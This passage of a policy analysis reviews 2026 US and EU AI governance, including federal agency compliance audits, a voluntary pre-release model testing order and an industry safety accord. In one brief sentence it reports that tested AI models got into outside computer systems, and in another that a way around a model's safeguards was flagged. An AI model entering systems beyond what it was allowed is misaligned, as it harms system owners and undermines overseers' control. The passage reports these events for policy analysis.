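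The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category must go to a single review body, which can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects do not qualify. Scientists who discover that their work has become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose federal funding for up to five years.

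Funding agencies set up the review body, despite the word "independent" in its name, and its members include officials. It makes recommendations, but the agencies still decide what to fund. It is therefore not quite an outside enforcer, although it can check scientists' statements in a way the 2017 framework did not.

Scientists had already called the 2025 order vague and too broad, in comments summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and worried that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. After the full policy appeared, he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could make it anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

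The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). But the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban and praised case-by-case review for borderline experiments, because no list could cover everything.

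GAO found that the research had improved knowledge of how viruses infect people and spread. Experts broadly agreed that the research could be dangerous, but they did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to send their guidance to research institutions, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, with entries up to 16 November, listed no such guidance from NIH, and research that NIH had flagged was still on hold. The funding ban is having an effect, but the system for separating dangerous work from useful work is not yet running.

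### Why the submarine rules lasted

| | Who could challenge the people doing the work | Disaster behind the rules | Response of the profession | What became of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Separate technical and safety offices | Thresher | Broad acceptance, with lapses | In force since 1963 |
| NASA's technical authority | Engineers outside the programme's chain of command | Columbia | Accepted, though leaders disagreed about its structure | Rebuilt after a year, later weakened |
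| Microsoft's security programmes | A central security group until 2014 | Worms in 2001, then the 2023 breach | Accepted in principle, but it competed with new features | Process survived, priority faded, new programme since 2023 |
| Virus research rules | Reviewers who advised the funding agencies | Laboratory lapses, then Covid-19 | Divided | Replaced repeatedly |

SUBSAFE and NASA both separated technical decisions from responsibility for cost and schedule. The separation at NASA was less secure, because leaders could redesign it and later give the same person both responsibilities. Microsoft's central security group could argue with product teams, but the chief executive could close it. An independent authority seems to help most when its staff do not depend on the programme for their budget or promotion, and when no single person can abolish it.

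Funding also matters after the first year. The Navy pays for audits whether or not anything has gone wrong. Microsoft paused Windows development once, and its later security work had to compete with new products for engineers. The 2026 virus policy requires universities to set up committees, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year, but provides no money for this. A small university could fail to comply simply because it lacks specialists.

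The Navy's rule was also unusually easy to accept. Submariners live inside the systems that SUBSAFE protects, and shipyard staff sometimes join them on sea trials, as the civilians on Thresher had. People could agree about whether a pipe joint leaked, whereas virologists have to judge whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and competent people may disagree about that. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for this reason. Some of the opposition might disappear if scientists knew what the rule prohibited, though criteria would not persuade those who think the research is worth the risk.

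A disaster can make people accept burdens they would otherwise resist, but the people who remember it leave. If 8 per cent of staff leave each year, fewer than one in five of those employed at the time of the disaster will remain after twenty years. The Navy found complacency in SUBSAFE about two decades after the loss of Thresher. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after the shuttle Challenger, and investigators found similarities to the earlier accident. Microsoft's major breach came 21 years after Gates's memo. Three cases are far too few to establish a typical interval, especially since people studied two of them because of a later failure.

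The Navy tries to make up for fading memories with training. SUBSAFE staff learn about Thresher every year, including those born long after it sank, and Sullivan has lectured on what the Naval Sea Systems Command, or NAVSEA, calls "the cycle of safety culture". This works partly because everyone agrees that the Navy's own practices contributed to the loss. Covid-19 killed millions of people and gave politicians a strong reason to tighten the rules on virus research. But scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory had anything to do with the pandemic. As a result, many virologists don't see it as a failure of their own that they need to remember.

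## Audits and interviews on AI rules inside government

Since 2019, presidents and Congress have repeatedly told American federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. These mandates closely resemble the minister's testing order. Researchers have mostly studied their results by reading what agencies publish, so there is better evidence about the agencies' paperwork than about what they actually do.

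### The Stanford audit of 45 requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked three mandates line by line. President Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership promoted AI research and required agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. His December 2020 order on trustworthy AI set principles for agencies' own systems and required a public inventory of them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 mainly told central offices to issue guidance and build an AI workforce.

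The Stanford team listed every instruction in the three texts, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and left out one whose deadline had not arrived, which gave 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence of each. They counted a requirement as implemented if the product existed, even if it was late, or if public information strongly suggested that agencies were complying. They counted it as not implemented if a deadline had passed with no sign of the product, or if the evidence strongly suggested that agencies were not complying. They marked the rest as unknown, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

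| Mandate | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study is best known for finding that fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements could be verified as implemented; the exact share was 27 per cent. Agencies may have implemented more, because the status of 26 requirements was unknown. If they had carried out all 26, the rate would be 84 per cent. This range is too wide to show how far agencies complied, but it does show how little an outsider could check.

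The results on inventories are more informative because the order required agencies to publish them, so a missing inventory is itself a failure to comply. The team looked for each one at the government's suggested address, through a web search, on the agency's site and in a federal AI library. Of 220 agencies that the order might cover, 168 had neither published an inventory nor listed any systems in a parent department's. Some of these may have had no AI to report, but an earlier survey had found AI at 49 of the agencies, and 23 of those had published nothing.

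Some of the published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition on travellers and has a public website about it, but the Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the system. The Department of Energy reported 45 uses of AI from three offices, although another of its offices had publicised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

Only five of 41 agencies had published the required plan for regulating AI. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, whereas the health department, HHS, identified 11 relevant laws and four planned regulations. The government had never published a list of the agencies that owed a plan, so researchers had to work out the 41 themselves, and some of the 36 without a published plan may not have been required to produce one.

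### Whether the gaps were resistance

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity, made worse by vague orders. Agencies had too few experts and too little attention from their leaders, and they had to work out for themselves whether the orders covered them and what counted as AI. The difference between large and small agencies fits this explanation, though small agencies probably also had less AI to report. Among agencies with more than 400 employees, 47 of 125 had systems in a published inventory, compared with five of the 95 smaller ones.

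Three of the four unmet duties under the AI in Government Act belonged to two central offices, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce. The fourth required agencies to publish plans consistent with an OMB memo, but OMB had not yet issued it, so even willing agencies could not comply.

The audit included no interviews and did not measure staffing, so its explanation is an inference. Later events suggest that attention mattered at least as much as skill. The team released its first results in December 2022, and by August 2023 at least eight agencies that had missed the March 2022 deadline, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, had posted an inventory or an explanation. Publicity seems to have affected them much as the decoy visits affected the Rajasthan police.

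Agencies may also have expected the 2020 order not to last, since Trump signed it weeks before leaving office. Lawrence and colleagues mention this possibility but cannot test it. But Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law at the end of 2022, and GAO still included the order among its sources of federal AI requirements in 2025.

### The Biden order and its deadlines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. GAO examined 13 of the order's management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The requirements included setting up a White House AI council and planning how to recruit specialists.

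The large improvement in the completion rate, from 27 to 100 per cent, may partly reflect who had to do the work and what they were asked to do. Most of it fell to offices close to the president, such as OMB, and creating a council only required someone to convene it. The order also named the responsible office and asked for a specific product, which Kennedy found makes a response far more likely. Completing the 13 requirements shows that agencies could meet such deadlines, but it is little evidence of whether anyone tested an AI system more carefully.

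An OMB memo of March 2024, M-24-10, set harder requirements. Agencies had to set up governance boards by June and publish plans by September, according to the health-technology association HIMSS (2024). By 1 December they had to review every AI system that could affect people's rights or safety and apply minimum practices to it. Otherwise, they had to stop using the system or get a waiver or a one-year extension, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

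Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, seven weeks after that deadline. Most executive orders survive the next president's term. The memo stayed in force until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21 and gave agencies another year to comply. An agency that had obtained a one-year extension in December 2024 therefore never had to meet the old memo's requirements, and didn't need to resist them to avoid them. Its new deadline was 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original one.

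### What the replacement memo kept

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and quality of data | Kept, with expected benefits, costs and the signature of someone who accepts the risk |
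| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Reassessment on a schedule the agency sets |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | Agencies must document possible effects on civil rights |
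| Public notice | Required, in plain language | Consultation encouraged |
| Opting out | Required for AI that affects rights | Dropped |
| Challenging a decision | Human review and remedies | Remedies or appeals |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer grants them and tells OMB | Same procedure |
| Pilot projects | No separate exemption | Exempt from the full requirements if small, short and centrally tracked |

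Most of the safeguards survived under another name, and the signature accepting the risk is arguably an improvement, because it makes one person answerable. A researcher who counted revoked orders would wrongly record the Biden policy as a complete failure.

The public bore most of the losses. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the new memo kept inventories, appeals and human oversight but removed notice and the right to opt out. Appeals are less useful without notice, because people who don't know that AI affected a decision have little reason to challenge it on those grounds.

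Nobody has shown why OMB kept as much as it did. The safeguards may have had support in both parties, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology has suggested. Agencies had also already created the boards and appointed the chief AI officers, so abolishing the system would have meant undoing that work. That would fit Patashnik's argument that reforms last when they create institutions.

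Langevin is mainly concerned that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency, and agencies differ greatly in what they can do. Some chief AI officers have a dedicated staff, while others combine the job with unrelated work. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedure for waivers. Even agencies that complied fully would be left with gaps in the guidance. GAO asked experts to name the main privacy challenges in using AI, and found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of the ten they named (Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

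### What agencies had done by April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the new deadline and checked their inventories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do among the agencies that gave details. It had 90 high-impact systems in use, which help staff with tasks such as reviewing breast exams, and it filled in all nine compliance fields for them. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor and NASA each reported a single high-impact system and said the system had the required safeguards. But NASA's inventory showed that staff had not finished the independent review and were still developing the monitoring.

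Other agencies reduced their obligations by changing how they classified their tools. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But they came around the deadline and removed all the requirements at once, so an auditor would want to know how staff use the tools.

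FedScoop identified only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the independent review even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because an agency has to justify each one and report it to OMB, whereas an agency that publishes nothing may face only questions from a reporter.

Transportation, Commerce, Justice, HHS and Homeland Security, whose immigration agents use a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify, had neither posted an update nor answered those questions. A partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse for missing a deadline known a year ahead. Lack of expertise is also a weak explanation, since HHS had written the most thorough plan in the Stanford audit and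 Langevin had praised Homeland Security's AI governance only weeks earlier. The five departments may have resisted the requirements, given them low priority, or done work that they had not published.

FedScoop relied on the agencies' own statements and inventories. Nobody outside the agencies observed the tests, so a completed inventory field could reflect a careful review or a sentence copied from a template.

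In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including summarising candidates' applications, were generally not high-impact (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). This may be a narrow reading of the term. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the exemption requires the deciding official to review the underlying record independently, and a system becomes high-impact if officials merely approve its output. An agency must also document its reasoning for its chief AI officer.

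That distinction is defensible in principle, but busy officials may not keep to it. The same memo asks agencies to use AI to help cut the average time to hire to 80 days, which gives officials a reason to rush their reviews. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other agencies are as short of staff, they could exempt hiring tools without reviewing them properly.

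### Grants, where neither memo applied

Both memos exempted federal grants, so grants give a rough idea of what agencies do when no one requires safeguards. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices inviting grant applications from 2009 to 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the notices for AI terms, read the 633 matches, and kept the 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Nine of the 407, about 2 per cent, set any criteria or conditions specific to AI.

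The housing department had paid for security cameras to reduce crime in public housing. In 2023, it discovered that some local officials were using them with facial recognition to track tenants and find grounds for eviction. The department said the officials had broken no rules, then banned automated surveillance in future grants.

OMB told agencies they could voluntarily apply the practices in its AI memo, M-24-10, to grants. Bateyko and Levy read 22 agencies' plans for following the memo and found two passing mentions of grants. Most of the period they studied came before the memo, so many agencies had no federal model to copy when they wrote their grant notices. The study also covers only the notices, so it would miss conditions that an agency added to the final award. The study still suggests that few agencies adopt AI safeguards without being told to.

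### How German officials describe compliance

Documents cannot show how staff feel about the people who enforce the rules. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one city).

The officials said well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, as with data protection. Separate units handled this oversight, and some could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at set points, such as when starting a project or adding a feature, and often described the relationship as adversarial. Approval could take several rounds of changes. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", reducing a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it.

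Self-censorship is hard to classify. The rule is working as intended when a team drops a risky feature because it expects a veto. If a team drops a useful feature to avoid months of argument, the loss does not appear in any register. Leaving a feature out of the application and adding it later is resistance. The interviews do not show how often each happens.

Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams, where compliance staff helped run the project, reported better results and less friction. This is only weak support for the case for ownership, because the people praising the arrangement had taken part in it. All six interviewees had also taken a course on AI in the public sector that the study's first author coordinated, and they may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Six interviews can show that such conflicts occur, but the researchers caution against applying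 the results directly to other countries.

### The testing centre and its sponsors

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to assess advanced AI models. The institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Early in Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

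In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director to resign, within days of his starting. He had worked for the AI company Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since filled in.

In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop releasing its assessments of AI models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Their reasons were related to security, because some models could now carry out cyberattacks. The centre kept testing models privately, but officials who supported it feared for its future.

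In October, a news report said that the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). On 8 November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

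None of these accounts describes staff refusing to test models or publish results. Their superiors changed the centre's name, removed a director and stopped the reports, apparently without needing a vote in Congress. The centre therefore lacked the protections of an insulated agency, although it could look independent to readers of its reports. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but the reports did not resume. By contrast, a statute requires agencies to publish AI inventories, and that requirement has survived two changes of president.

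The centre did have outside supporters, including OpenAI, which urged policymakers to give it more money and backing. This may have helped to keep it open. But the centre also evaluates OpenAI's models, and an agency that relies on the companies it evaluates for political support has a reason to avoid upsetting them. There is no evidence that the centre softened a result for that reason.

Some observers think that moving closer to the White House might bring the centre money and influence from officials who take an interest in its work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics worry that those officials could alter or hold back findings that embarrass the industry or the administration. Because the reports have stopped, outsiders have little way to tell whether that is happening. Any gain would also depend on Cairncross and Kratsios, whose successors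 may not want the tests.

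## The record of government AI safety rules placed on companies

The American testing centre can examine an unreleased AI model only if the company that built it agrees. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order to make such access routine. The draft told agencies to set up a review process that companies could decline to join. President Trump still called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony.

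### The draft with a 90-day window

Officials had become worried about Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, said could exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The window would close at that release, not at the later public release, as news reports often described it.

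Some companies wanted a much shorter review period, such as 14 days, according to two unnamed sources quoted in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes). A company that took part would launch later than a rival that did not. The government might also have struggled to keep up with new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a policy analyst's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window and one with a 14-day window.

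### Who persuaded Trump

On 21 May Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Most accounts say David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, changed his mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, citing Politico and others, reports that Sacks phoned the president that Thursday morning and surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. Gizmodo, also citing Politico, says they spoke on Wednesday night.

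The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also made last-minute calls. Musk denied this and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Gizmodo mentions another explanation for Trump's decision, that leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein thought Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he may not have needed much persuading.

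In September, Mint reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had told others that Sacks persuaded the president in a late call. This supports the main account, but only at third hand, because unnamed people told reporters what Wiles had said about the call.

The Sacks call very probably took place, given how many reports there are of it, but it is harder to show that it caused the cancellation. The news organisations may have relied on the same few officials, who had a reason to blame an outsider for the collapse of their order, and Musk and Meta had a reason to deny any part in it. The signing had already been delayed several times, so Trump may already have been hesitating. Details can also change in retelling. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to a source explaining Trump's decision, whereas Lennett (2026),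 in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes it to Sacks. Late objections probably contributed to the cancellation, but the press accounts cannot establish that Trump would otherwise have signed.

### What changed between May and June

Trump privately signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90. The lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable difference, the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). In both versions, the NSA decides which models are covered, agencies have 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and nothing in the section on AI models authorises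 compulsory licensing.

The two texts are better evidence of what the objectors gained than any account of a phone call. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would one day become compulsory, but the clause against licensing was already in the draft and did not change. The window was shortened, as the companies had asked, but remained about twice as long as some of them wanted. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice-President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war".

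The companies had a good deal of input into the order. According to Mint, a White House team spent months negotiating and consulted a range of executives. The consultation did not produce agreement on the terms, and some companies used it to bargain for a shorter review. Someone who read only the signed order would not see that the terms had been weakened, because that order never offered more than 30 days.

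### How voluntary the reviews became

The government soon used stronger tools than the order provided. In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon flagged a way around a model's safeguards. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article relaying CNBC, reports that the government blocked two Anthropic models and restored access after weeks of negotiation. It also reports that OpenAI limited its new models to trusted partners at the government's request.

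Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that both companies eventually got the government's go-ahead before a wide release. The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its market, and might reasonably have felt it had less choice than that statement implies.

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing a few days later, according to people familiar with the plans quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that relays Axios. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen the draft but not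 the final version.

The White House declined to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there was little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that information about offensive hacking is worth keeping private. Both could be right about different parts of the document. The NSA's test questions may need to stay secret, but telling companies whether the rules apply to them would not help attackers. Without the text, outsiders also cannot check whether the framework has changed how anyone tests a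 model.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the accord's four layers of control. On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed dates for the four layers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates, citing a White House statement.

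| Layer | What the company agreed to | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities and for entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
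| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The AI Responsibility Accord creates no legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open whether governments should turn the measures into law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

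The second layer requires little new, since many developers already had internal safety teams, as the law firm notes. The third could matter more, but an auditor whom the company hires and who reports to its board is not an outside enforcer in the sense used here. The auditor can find faults but cannot stop a launch. Much of the third layer's effect also depends on whether auditors can examine models before release and whether anyone outside the company reads their reports.

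Compliance could not be measured when the White House announced the deadlines, because none had arrived yet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting turned general promises into dated ones, which makes a failure easier to notice. Whether companies hire an auditor by 31 December is easy to verify if they name the firm, but hiring one shows only that the audit can begin.

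The officials who agreed the dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October and asked to report within 120 days. The task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Scott Kupor, its vice-chair, said the government should be able to verify companies' claims and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). He pointed to existing product liability law, which mostly applies after someone has been harmed.

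### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is backed by fines. Its most detailed duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

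| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Critics of the delay have good evidence that companies and governments wanted it. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing and asked for a pause. The following month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. Critics argue that the organisations that would have to comply weakened the law before it applied to them, much as some American companies had shortened the review window.

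The European Commission argued that the regulatory system was not ready. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline. Many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the law, and the Commission itself was late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. A hospital supplier trying to comply in August 2026 would have had trouble finding out exactly how to do so.

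The lack of readiness was real, but it was partly connected to the lobbying. Industry experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write the standards, and governments that disliked the law could choose how quickly to set up an authority. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, and by the new dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around but which delay the duties even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are finished by late 2027 and governments postpone the law again, lack of readiness will be a much weaker explanation. The Omnibus also tightened the law by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

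The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have taken effect on schedule. Since August 2025 developers of new models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

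These duties were easier to start on time because they apply to a small number of companies with large legal departments, and one central body enforces them instead of 27 governments. The developers also had a voluntary code of practice to guide them, which they had helped to draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the law but must show its compliance in some other way. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, which is too recent for anyone to tell whether the duties have changed what developers do.

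### New York's hiring audits

New York City has had an enforceable AI law for longer, and researchers have measured how employers responded. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will be used. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75 (30 divided by 40). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1,500, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

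The city twice delayed enforcement while it wrote the rules, and began enforcing the law in July 2023, six months after it took effect. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore treat the output as one factor among several and decide that the law does not apply.

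For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Audits therefore turned up for under 5 per cent of the employers, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a tool that the law covered. The rate for audits would be nearly half if 10 per cent of the employers used such a tool, and about 6 per cent if 80 per cent did. The study's title refers to this problem, since a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool fell outside the definition.

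In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its rules on AI hiring tools. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

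Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because the employers that give candidates no notice are the least likely to draw complaints. The department found one violation, while the auditors found 17 potential violations, which they did not prove. The gap suggests that the department also missed violations in the cases it did review. The chance of being checked, one term in the compliance inequality, was close to zero, so a larger fine would have made little difference.

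Besides saving the cost of an audit, employers that publish nothing may lower their risk of being sued. A published audit showing that a tool favours men could help a rejected woman sue, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a small fine that the city seldom imposes. The law therefore made disclosure riskier than silence for some of the employers with the worst tools.

### The case for voluntary schemes

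The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a partnership with industry and contrasts it with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that such schemes are quicker than laws, use companies' expertise and encourage cooperation.

The American schemes were quick. Agencies completed the framework 60 days after the June order, whereas the AI Act's first high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Part of the difference is that a scheme without obligations leaves less to argue about, though the May draft still collapsed over its terms. Compulsory measures can also be quick. The export controls on Anthropic took effect within weeks of the June order.

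Companies also know far more than governments about the models they build. A former federal official told CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that earlier government evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, though the official thought agencies were now ready to test models themselves. Companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them in designing tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a test applies or what happens when a model fails, because a failed test can stop a launch. Employers in New York knew the most about their hiring tools and also decided whether the law covered them, and outsiders could learn very little.

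Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company's negotiations with the government "a very productive process" a day after OpenAI had announced a wide release and soon after the government had restricted a competitor. His praise is therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when they can refuse without risk. Cooperation among companies also poses a legal problem. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute could give the companies clearer permission to work together.

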